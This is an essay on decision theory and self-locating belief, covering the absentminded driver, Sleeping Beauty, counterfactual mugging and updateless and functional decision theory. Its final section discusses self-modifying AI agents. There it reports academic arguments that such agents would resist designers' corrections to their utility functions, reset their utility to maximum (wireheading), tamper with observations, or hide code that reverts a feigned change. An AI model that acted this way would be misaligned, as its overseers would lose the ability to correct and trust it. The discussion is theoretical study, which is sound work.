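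Piccione and Rubinstein mention a second rule for self-locating beliefs. The driver could give each possible trip its ordinary probability and then divide that probability equally among the exits on the trip. When p is 2/3, the probability of being at the first exit is then 2/3 instead of 3/5.

The same choice of rules arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget the first waking before the second, so she can't tell which waking it is. "Halfers" say that her probability for heads should still be 1/2. "Thirders" count wakings, of which only a third follow heads on average, so they say 1/3. The driver who gives 3/5 to the first exit follows the thirder's rule.

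Schwarz says in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) that the paradox arises only for thirders, but Piccione and Rubinstein think their case is just as puzzling for halfers. Which of them is right depends on how the driver calculates. If he holds fixed the halfer's probability of 2/3 that he is at the first exit while choosing a new strategy, he will switch to driving on with probability 5/12. If he instead judges each strategy by the beliefs he would have if he followed it, the halfer's expected utility at an exit is 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar, so he keeps to his plan.

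That second method is how an evidential decision theorist would reason, since she treats her choice at one exit as evidence about the other. As Schwarz's *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015) emphasizes, the analysis depends on her decision theory as well as on her rule for self-locating beliefs. If we let the causal theorist take her other act as given and require her choice to be stable, the four combinations lead to these probabilities of driving on:

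| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theorist | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Evidential theorist | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Only the causal thirder and the evidential halfer keep to the best plan. Thirding gives more weight to trips that include two exits, and evidential reasoning counts what the driver does at both exits. An evidential thirder combines these two adjustments and so counts the longer trips twice, while a causal halfer makes neither and gives them too little weight.

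A bookmaker can exploit both mistakes. Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, he offers a bet that wins her $1.10 on heads and loses her $1 on tails. A causal halfer accepts, but on tails she accepts twice and loses $2. Piccione and Rubinstein give a bet like this as a kind of money pump against the halfer's rule. To make her loss certain, the bookmaker can add a fair bet before the coin toss that loses her $1.55 on heads and wins her $1.55 on tails. She then loses 45 cents either way. An evidential halfer would refuse the bet offered on waking, because she would expect to accept it twice on tails.

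He changes the waking bet for the evidential thirder so that it wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or 33 cents, and accepts. If she has also taken a bet before the toss that wins $2.50 on heads and loses $2.50 on tails, she loses 50 cents whichever way the coin lands.

Unlike the Dutch book against the gambler at the racetrack, these are poor evidence about what Beauty should believe. Her beliefs on waking could be reasonable, and a different decision theory would protect her without changing them. These Dutch books do show that a rule for self-locating beliefs and a rule for choosing acts can each seem sensible and yet together conflict with the plan the agent made in advance.

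### Whether the right beliefs can rescue a causal theorist

If thirding leads a causal theorist back to the driver's best plan, it might also lead her to the best plan in Newcomb's Problem. The predictor might simulate her, in which case she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, taking only the opaque box gives her a half chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it and a half chance of merely losing the $1,000 in the transparent box. She therefore expects to gain $499,500 by taking only the opaque box, on purely causal grounds.

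Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this idea extends. They judge which advance strategy is best as an evidential theorist would, by conditioning on the strategy. In the simplest case, everything that depends on the agent's choice is an exact copy of her. A causal thirder can then stick to a strategy if and only if no slight shift towards any act would raise its advance value. The best strategy always passes this test, as Piccione and Rubinstein had shown. Cooper and colleagues also cite Briggs (2010) on the subject.

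Other strategies can pass the test too. In one of their examples, Dorothea is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who reasons much as she does. Theodora decides twice, taking a drug in between that makes her forget the first decision, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder assigns probability 6/7 to being in a simulation.

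| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

All three strategies are stable for a causal thirder. The third is the best available and the second is the worst. She can carry out the best strategy if she already expects to follow it, but her beliefs don't lead her to it if she expects to follow a different one.

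Cooper and colleagues also define a more general rule, because most predictors presumably don't work by counting the votes of simulations. Under this rule, the more that small changes in the agent's strategy affect what happens in a given position, the more weight she gives to being in that position. They prove that the rule makes the best advance strategy acceptable to a causal theorist whenever what happens is a differentiable function of her strategy, meaning that the function has no jumps or sharp corners. If it has corners but no jumps, she can approximate the problem with more and more simulations, and some sequence of acceptable strategies will approach the best one.

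With jumps, there may be no solution. A predictor who rewarded only people who randomized with a probability of exactly one half would create a jump, since the slightest change of strategy would lose the whole reward. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs makes the best strategy acceptable to a causal theorist. They call a rule reasonable if it has the agent give some probability to being any exact copy of herself that may exist, treat her act as making the same act by that copy more likely, and give no probability to being in a situation that is certain not to arise. They also show that their positive results can fail if the things that depend on her strategy don't randomize independently of one another.

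Even where the rule works, it can require Dorothea to doubt something she can see. Suppose that she and her twin, Theodora, decide once each and wear shoes of different colours, so Dorothea can look down and see that she isn't Theodora. If she therefore gives no probability to being Theodora, she will defect, although she would have planned to cooperate. To keep to her plan, she has to give some probability to being Theodora despite what she sees. Cooper and colleagues allow such beliefs because they want to find out which beliefs would justify the best strategy. A causal theorist who starts from her evidence may see no reason to hold them. Evidential theorists can also run into trouble when the people an agent might be are not the same as the people whose choices are correlated with hers. Cooper and colleagues support this point by citing Conitzer's 2015 Dutch book against Sleeping Beauties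 who follow evidential decision theory.

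## Paying for a coin toss that is already lost

The driver has trouble with his plan because he can't tell one exit from the other. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an agent who has forgotten nothing and knows exactly where she is, but still wants to depart from the plan she would have made beforehand.

She gets a visit from Omega, a predictor that never lies and can work out what she would do in any situation. Omega tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

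| Strategy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better strategy before the toss, but after tails it only loses her $100. A causal decision theorist refuses because paying has no good effects. An evidential theorist leaves $1,000 behind in Newcomb's Problem, but she refuses here too. She already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can't be evidence that she will get the $10,000.

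Before the toss, the paying strategy is better than the refusing strategy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time. If they are right with probability a, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a).

An agent who knew about the game beforehand could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. Nesov rules this out by having her first hear of the game after the coin has landed. A resolute chooser needn't pay either, since she has never adopted a plan about Omega. Even an agent who had committed herself to paying would keep her money under the rule Gauthier applied to failed threats, because paying leaves her worse off than if she had never made the commitment.

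### One act in two terms

In the proof that planning and acting agree, the value of a strategy s before any observation was

V(s) = Σ P(e) × EU(s(e) | e)

and each term contained just one of the strategy's acts. Omega's game has two possible observations but only one choice, s(tails). Write H for what the agent gets on heads and T for what she gets on tails. Then

V(s) = ½ × H(s(tails)) + ½ × T(s(tails))

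Both terms depend on the same act, so switching from paying to refusing raises the second term by 50 and lowers the first by 5,000. Once the agent conditions on tails, she gives heads a probability of zero and maximizes only T.

Omega's offer violates the fifth condition of the proof, that an outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would have done at some other choice point. The other five conditions can all hold. The agent wants only money, ranks options by expected utility, conditions on what she learns and forgets nothing. She can also accept, both before and after the toss, that what Omega pays on heads depends on what she would do on tails. The commuter whose friend gave her presents on rainy mornings was in the same position.

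So an agent with a constant utility function that doesn't refer to herself or to the present moment can have inconsistent strategies in the strict sense. If someone had described the game to her before the toss, she would have planned to pay, but she would have refused once the coin landed tails.

The conflict can arise without a being like Omega, as long as another player has a fair idea of how the agent thinks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game in which Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to another player, Bob. Suppose that Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she always hides her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob knows that a hidden card must be high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents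 on average. She should therefore plan to hide every card, but when she holds a low card, she would save 25 cents by showing it.

People have discussed online a symmetrical variant of Nesov's game in which the cost of refusing is certain. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Someone who pays on both sides always gains $9,900, while someone who refuses on both always gets nothing. An evidential theorist may pay in this version, since paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. A causal theorist refuses, because her choice now has no effect on what she would have done on the other side.

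### Choosing a strategy instead of an act

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes how an agent could pay Omega without having committed to it earlier. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which receives a record of all its memories and observations and must return an output. S should consider what would follow from each output it could return for that record. In this setup, the world is a larger program that runs S and may also run other programs whose results depend on what S would do.

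For Nesov's game, the larger program has two branches. On tails, it gives S the record "tails" and takes $100 if S returns "give". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return for "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give". If S starts with $100 and Omega predicts perfectly, returning "give" has an expected value of ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing. The difference is $4,950, the same as before the toss.

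S has received the record "tails", but it doesn't set the probability of the heads branch to zero, as conditioning would. This is why Dai's proposal came to be called updateless decision theory. S ignores a branch only if its own output makes no difference there.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate the proposal into two ideas. One is policy selection, in which the agent finds the best overall strategy and only then looks up what that strategy prescribes for its actual observations. They argue that this can't do worse than conditioning on the observations first, because a policy-selecting agent can still act on its updated beliefs when that is the best strategy, whereas an agent that always conditions first can't always carry out the best strategy. That is right if we measure success before the observations come in, but someone who refuses to pay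 Omega would dispute measuring it then.

Their main example is blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and an automated stock trader $150 million each unless the trader pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the trader will pay. A trader that decides after the release will pay, so he releases the virus, but he doesn't release it if the trader selects a policy, because that trader will refuse. A policy of refusing is easier to accept than a policy of paying Omega, because if the researcher predicts perfectly, the refusing trader never loses the $150 million, whereas someone with a policy of paying Omega loses $100 half the time.

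*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows that to act as it would have wanted to precommit, an agent must stop conditioning on its observations as well as compare strategies. If it compares strategies after conditioning on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it still refuses.

The second idea Soares and Fallenstein identify is that the agent should treat itself as choosing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds a theory around this idea. A functional decision theorist asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting its effects on everyone who computes or predicts that output. Her choice and a good prediction of it must match, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even though neither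 affects the other.

This develops Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic in Dallas and Minneapolis. A functional decision theorist doesn't imagine her procedure giving different outputs for the same input on different days, so in Newcomb's Problem she takes only the opaque box and needs no precommitment. She doesn't avoid smoking just because smokers tend to have a cancer-causing lesion, since the lesion doesn't predict her decision.

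But the calculator example alone doesn't justify paying Omega. Even if Omega's prediction matches her procedure perfectly, she won't get the $10,000 on tails. To justify paying, she has to keep counting the heads branch. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes the original definition of functional decision theory as combining updatelessness with a different notion of causality, and she pays because of the updatelessness.

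### A benefit she knows she won't get

Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning. One commenter compared it to a lottery. While you are out, your friend Bob buys you one of the last two tickets for $100, knowing that one of them wins $10,000. He picks the wrong one and asks for his money back. Most people would surely repay him. But other commenters noted that you will go on seeing Bob, and that he may have intended to give you the winnings whether or not you would have repaid him.

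Another commenter argued directly for paying. If Omega had instead apologized for not giving you $10,000, explaining that it had predicted you would refuse to pay, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter concluded that if you want to be that sort of person, you had better pay when the time comes. Parfit's example of the robber cast doubt on this last step.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the step, though he discusses blackmail rather than Nesov's game. If you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, he thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but he considers this irrelevant because not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". His point also applies to Nesov's game, because the $10,000 is no longer available after the coin lands tails.

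Schwarz also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Among people Omega has asked for money, those who refuse end up $100 better off than those who pay. If we include the people whose coins landed heads, those who would have paid do far better on average. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent might care about the second comparison, but he thinks the right test is how well a theory does in a wide range of problems, however they arose. He admits that he can't prove this to someone who prefers the other test.

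One reader replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who would refuse ever faces the demand, so functional decision theorists can't suffer the supposed losses. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. The reader's reply doesn't help with Nesov's game, because even a perfect predictor asks half of the people who would pay to hand over $100.

Another defence of paying is that you might be the predictor's simulation, a possibility that also gave causal theorists a reason to take one box. If Omega simulates you after heads, and you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, paying has an expected value of $4,950, provided that the simulation cares about the real person's money. Schwarz replied to a similar suggestion about blackmail that he was sure he was the real version of himself. Nesov also says only that Omega can predict your answer, which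 it might do without creating anyone who could wonder whether they were simulated.

In Schwarz's own counterexample, the agent accepts misery to secure an existence she already has. She is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. Her father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, she might well not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not exist. The theory therefore recommends having the child, although she exists whatever she does. The same reader objected that the story becomes contradictory if every generation reasons this way and the correlation is perfect. Schwarz had assumed only a significant probability that she wouldn't exist, and he couldn't see any sense in which functional decision theorists do better in this case.

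We could avoid the conflict by giving the agent different values. Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist with enough pride to refuse blackmailers. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that preferences can depend on what would have happened and still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, if the outcomes include what would have happened. So an agent could coherently value the $10,000 she would have received, and pay Omega because of it. Like Machina's mother with her fair coin toss, she would then be getting something she cares about. But Nesov's agent cares only about the money she actually has, so this doesn't tell her whether to pay.

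### The excuse that she couldn't bind herself

A conventional decision theorist could also reply that, before the toss, she would gladly have bound herself to pay, so perhaps her theory is fine and she only lacked the opportunity. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered a similar defence in 2004. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she takes every one and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused them all. We can't reason backwards from the last choice, as the proof did, because there isn't one. If Eve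 could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the general claim the Binding Principle. It holds that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if only agents who can't bind themselves get it. He rejects the principle because giving Eve a way to bind herself puts her in a different situation, and doing well there doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid these results without binding, and he constructs one.

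Under Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, an agent ranks comprehensive strategies, which prescribe an act for every decision problem she could face, by their expected utility according to her initial probabilities and utilities. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Unlike a resolute chooser, she doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier plan, so she can pay an Omega she had never heard of.

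Meacham concedes that such theories have odd results of their own. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink. Cohesive decision theory therefore implies that she should go, even though she will probably drink, whereas a sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz doubts that a bound agent makes a rational choice at all. He says that someone who has bound herself no longer decides anything when the time comes, but blindly executes her plan. He also denies that everyone would be wise to bind themselves in advance to take one box. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", the opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if a demon found that you would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's Problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge,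 but people who would take one box in the ordinary problem get $1,000, while people who would take two get $1,001,000. Which disposition pays better therefore depends on which game you are more likely to face.

A reader replied that life is full of situations like Newcomb's Problem, in which people reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. This seems right. But Schwarz answered that real people in such situations also care about integrity and about one another, and that this can make cooperation worthwhile without a new decision theory.

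### Which earlier standpoint

The choice of games matters even more for an updateless agent, because she has to weigh games she knows she isn't in. Commenters on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega visits with probability p and Omega visits otherwise. The strategy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p) on average, and refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

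An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega has appeared, any more than she can dismiss heads because the coin has landed tails. One defender suggested that for every being who rewards refusal, there might equally be another who secretly rewards payment, so that they cancel out. Whether they do depends on the probabilities the agent starts with.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks why the calculation gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so someone who knew enough physics could have predicted tails before the toss. If the agent's starting probability for heads is h, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only if h is above 1/101. An agent who starts out nearly certain of tails should therefore refuse to pay, even judging by her starting probabilities.

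Meacham prefers that the initial probabilities in his theory be the ones the agent ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Her first actual probabilities seem an arbitrary choice, since it is unclear why they should matter more than her latest ones. His choice works for a coin, but suppose Omega had looked up whether a distant digit of π was odd. Probabilities that obey the axioms give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal agent would have been certain of the digit even without evidence, and would refuse to pay. An ordinary person who hadn't calculated the digit would have given each answer a probability of one half, and would pay.

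*Embedded Agency* raises the related difficulty that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. No one can foresee them all. A more general objection is that an agent should act on her current probabilities, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theory in order to defend it. I think he is right, but he justifies his own theory by how well it matches our intuitions about cases, and few people's intuitions favour handing over the $100.

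### Supposing that a procedure gives a different answer

Dai and the functional decision theorists also need to say what would happen if a procedure that returns "refuse" returned "pay" instead. A deterministic procedure can only return what it does return, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Dai leaves this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" that forms beliefs about such things, and calls the problem open.

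Soares and Fallenstein show how one attempt fails. An evaluator searches for proofs of statements such as "if the program outputs High, the payoff is 3". Suppose High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. The evaluator can prove that the program doesn't output Medium. In ordinary logic, an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the evaluator can also prove "if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". It may then recommend Medium, although High is better. The problem disappears if the program is the evaluator itself, but Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory general account of such suppositions.

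Even a working theory could have unwelcome results. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a computer that can predict her each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. She writes 9, confident that the computer will predict this, and it writes 1. The computer ends up with less money because it can predict her choice.

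Schwarz doubts that functional decision theory needs impossible suppositions. He asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which is possible even if false. Meacham's theory similarly evaluates the supposition that the agent follows a given strategy. So this objection counts against particular versions of updateless choice, not against paying Omega in general.

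### Two probabilities for one coin

An agent who pays Omega can still believe that the coin landed tails, and Dai's second example shows why. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the algorithm must state a probability that the next ball is red, and it gets a score that rewards accuracy. It looks for the rule with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out, without explicitly conditioning on earlier draws. The best rule is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. After one red ball, this is 4/9, the same probability that conditioning gives.

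Here the sum calculated in advance again separates into independent parts. The algorithm's answer after a red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with a red ball, so it can choose that answer without considering the other orders. The same is true of ordinary bets on Omega's coin. If someone offers the agent a bet after she has heard the result, her best strategy from the earlier standpoint is to bet on tails at any odds. She can make that bet and then hand Omega $100. She also avoids the Dutch book against people who plan to depart from conditioning, because she never adopts a strategy certain to do worse than refusing every bet.

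Yudkowsky's comparison with probability therefore doesn't settle whether to pay. The agent who pays and the agent who refuses can agree that the probability of heads was one half before the toss and is zero now. They disagree only about which of those probabilities to multiply by $10,000.

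## A self-modifying agent that may rewrite how it decides

An updateless agent pays Omega because its decision theory requires it to. An agent with a more conventional theory could also pay if it could edit its own code before the coin toss to make itself do so. People can do little of this, but a computer program might be able to rewrite any part of itself. It could change its utility function or its decision procedure, which determines how it gets from beliefs and utilities to an act. An agent can have good reason to replace its decision procedure while keeping its utility function.

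### Why an agent would keep its utility function

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, illustrate the reasoning with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks, it evaluates the change by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually keep its current goal.

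Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent may care about the form of its own utility function. The function may take up so much storage that a shorter one would free useful resources. Or the agent may gain by letting others see that it has changed. For example, it might deter attackers by coming to value revenge even when taking revenge leaves it worse off.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on how the agent values its future. At each step in their model, the agent acts in the world and also chooses the utility function, or the whole policy, that it will use at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps exponentially.

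Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command resets its utility function to give the maximum value of 1 whatever happens. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, that the program wins 60% of its games, and that each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Winning every game from the next one on is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and winning 60% of them is worth 6. After the reset, the program would have no reason to play well, so suppose it would never win again.

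| Agent | Utility function it applies to later games | Player it expects in later games | Value of resetting | Value of not resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Itself as it is now | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Itself as it is now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Itself as modified | 0 | 6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. The hedonistic agent's optimal choice is always to install a utility function that gives everything the maximum value. This holds even if the agent correctly foresees how badly it will then act, because the new function will rate the results as highly as any others. The ignorant agent doesn't take into account that a modification will affect its later acts, so it is indifferent between modifying itself and not, and may damage itself by accident.

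The realistic agent values an act that installs a new policy π′ as

E[u + γ × V(π′)]

where u is the utility of the present step, γ is the discount factor, and V(π′) is what the new policy will achieve according to the agent's present utility function. If its first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function.

The proof resembles the one about the commuter's strategies. Every observation in the model has a positive probability, so acting badly after any one of them lowers a policy's expected utility, and an agent that chooses optimally will not install such a policy. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The proof covers only situations that the agent's own acts can lead to, so an installed policy may still prescribe something foolish for a situation that never comes up.

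Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that a realistic agent has some optimal policy that never modifies itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent. The new theorem applies to every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that speeds up the agent's calculations.

Having a utility function therefore doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to keep it. The agent must also foresee what a modification will do and judge the result by what it wants now. Miller and colleagues offer a different account of machines that choose an easily satisfied utility function. In their view, such a machine only ever wanted a high score from whatever function it had, and we were wrong to think it cared about chess. On this reading, the hedonistic agent has always had one constant goal, and resetting the function is a good way to achieve it.

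A realistic agent may also keep a utility function that its designers regret. If they made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will prefer to stop learning, because its later self would pursue a different goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that it shows wins, since tampering changes what the program observes and not its utility function.

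### Changing what one wants to influence others

The theorem assumes that the agent's modifications do not affect what it will observe. This rules out cases in which others react to its code, such as Omohundro's third exception.

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects that doing so will better satisfy its current one. This will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine that wants paperclips may not be able to get more of them just by acting differently, because the better behaviour may include changing its utility function. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you, and destroy everything you value, unless you adopt the utility function he has chosen.

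In a less violent example, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. She doesn't believe the promise, because once she has been nice, the machine will gain nothing by rewarding her. If the machine visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, she will believe it, and the machine will do better by its old utility function. A paperclip maker that expects attacks could also exploit its enemies by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to green paperclips. Anyone who wants to hurt it will then make green paperclips, which still count as paperclips under its old utility function.

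A series of such changes can end badly, even if each looks like an improvement at the time. Suppose that a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to weight the two products equally. They then meet a third machine that values thumbtacks, wants to eliminate paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its utility function. If they expect 100 of each product after a war, and 1,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips if they give in, then war is worth 100 by their shared function and giving in is worth 500. They therefore adopt the third machine's utility function, and the former paperclip maker now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

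The agent could have protected itself by adding, along with the first change, a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. But allies might trust it less if it kept this link to its old goal. They also have to consider that the agent may only be pretending to have changed, or may have hidden a program in its code that will change it back.

A machine that makes such a bargain no longer has a constant utility function, so its later acts are not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. It resembles the public in Rogoff's proposal, which does better by its own standards after appointing a central banker with different ones. But whether the machine needs to change what it wants depends partly on how it makes decisions. Gauthier's promise-keeper helps her neighbour without a new desire, because the way she deliberates leads her to honour worthwhile commitments.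 If Alice could see that the machine decided this way, she could trust it to pay her even though it still cared only about paperclips. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters to their examples but leave it aside. The villain with the brain scanner is different because he demands a particular utility function, regardless of what the agent would do with it.

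### A rewrite with a date on it

Yudkowsky introduced the idea of reflective consistency to study changes of decision procedure. A decision procedure is reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one, even if she can't rewrite herself. Joyce's Rachel had this wish but still took the $1,000.

An agent that plans one act and expects to choose another is always reflectively inconsistent, since it wishes its future procedure would choose differently. But an agent can also be reflectively inconsistent without expecting to depart from its plan. Causal theorists can deny that any of their preferences reverse between the day before the prediction and the day of the choice, yet Yudkowsky thinks they should concede that they would rather have a different procedure. The exception is a causal theorist who values clear thinking more than any sum of money. She would refuse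 to change, but only because her utility function depends on which procedure she uses.

A self-modifying causal theorist who expects to meet the predictor will want to become an agent that takes only the opaque box. In the 2008 discussion in which he compared Dallas with Minneapolis, Yudkowsky said he had worked out what such a program would turn itself into if it started running on July 11, 2018. The modified program would take one box if the prediction came from a causal interaction with it after that date, and would otherwise keep choosing as a causal decision theorist.

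Suppose the program expects to play once against a perfect predictor. The predictor will use either a copy of the program's code made on July 10 or a scan made on July 12. Let q be the probability the program assigns to the opaque box being full if the predictor uses the old copy. On July 11, the program compares three rules.

| Rule | Predictor uses the copy of July 10 | Predictor uses the scan of July 12 |
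|---|---|---|
| Remain a causal theorist | q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always take one box | q × 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Take one box only if the prediction depends on its state after July 11 | q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The third rule is at least as good as the others in both columns, so the program adopts it. Its choice then depends on when the predictor got its information, not on when it made the prediction. If somebody finds the old copy in 2030 and uses it to fill the boxes that year, the program will still take both.

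The opaque box will probably be empty, because a perfect predictor could have worked out from the old copy that the program was going to adopt the third rule. If the program had been going to adopt the second rule, the box would hold a million dollars. The program can compute this too, but it treats whatever follows from the old copy as beyond its influence, so it uses the same q for all three rules.

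Yudkowsky concluded that the ability to self-modify doesn't remove the source of the conflict and "just makes one temporal self win out over all the others." The program of July 11 binds all its successors to its plan, but if it had considered the matter on July 4, it would have chosen a rule with the earlier date. The two rules prescribe different acts whenever the prediction depends on the program's state between those dates. Similarly, the timing of an irrelevant decision determined how many boxes the causal theorist with the peppermint took.

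This accurately describes what the rewrite does, but a causal theorist needn't accept it as a criticism. She thinks the date marks the limit of what the program could still influence when it chose the rule, and that a plan should respect that limit. Calling the limit arbitrary assumes that the program should take into account what an old copy of its code implies.

In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky seems at first to describe a more thorough conversion. For each possible decision, an agent called Gloria works out how well the sort of person who makes it does, then she makes the decision with the best result. Reena, a causal theorist, fears that she may find herself in the middle of a problem like Newcomb's without warning, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do. Yudkowsky sets no date limit on this resolution. By her own causal reasoning, though, Reena should exclude predictors who have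 already examined her, since copying Gloria in those cases would lose her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

The paper later describes this limit as a "blind spot" and compares it with a bug in another imaginary agent, Abby. Whenever Abby has exactly four options, she picks the one that comes first in the alphabet. Offered an eight percent chance of $100, a fifty percent chance of $1,000, a ninety percent chance of $10,000 and a ten percent chance of $10, she takes the eight percent chance. She can recognize the bug if she compares her procedure with one alternative, but if she considers four procedures at once, she will choose among them alphabetically too. Similarly, a causal theorist who thinks about changing her procedure after the prediction will decide that it is too late to change, and too late to become someone who thinks otherwise.

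### The Alphabetical Box

An agent can wish for a different decision procedure even when nothing is wrong with its present one. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence offers a mother $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B. It will kill her daughter unless she takes box A because it comes first alphabetically. Choosing box A because she has worked out that it is safer won't save the child, since the superintelligence reads her thoughts and will kill the child if she chooses by that calculation.

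If she can rewrite herself, she should become an agent that maximizes expected utility except in this one situation, where it chooses alphabetically. Expected utility maximization is therefore reflectively inconsistent in this problem. That hardly counts against it, and a decision procedure that ruled out the change would be worse.

Passing the test doesn't show that a procedure is good, either. An agent that always chose the alphabetically first option would never want to switch from "alphabetical decision theory" to causal or evidential decision theory, because "alphabetical" comes first.

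Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency as a fault only in problems he considers fair. In a fair problem, an agent's results depend on what it decides, or on what it is the sort of agent to decide, but not on how it reaches the decision. The Alphabetical Box fails this test and Newcomb's Problem passes it, as long as the predictor doesn't care how people choose. (Nozick's original predictor did care a little, because it left the box empty for anyone it expected to toss a coin.)

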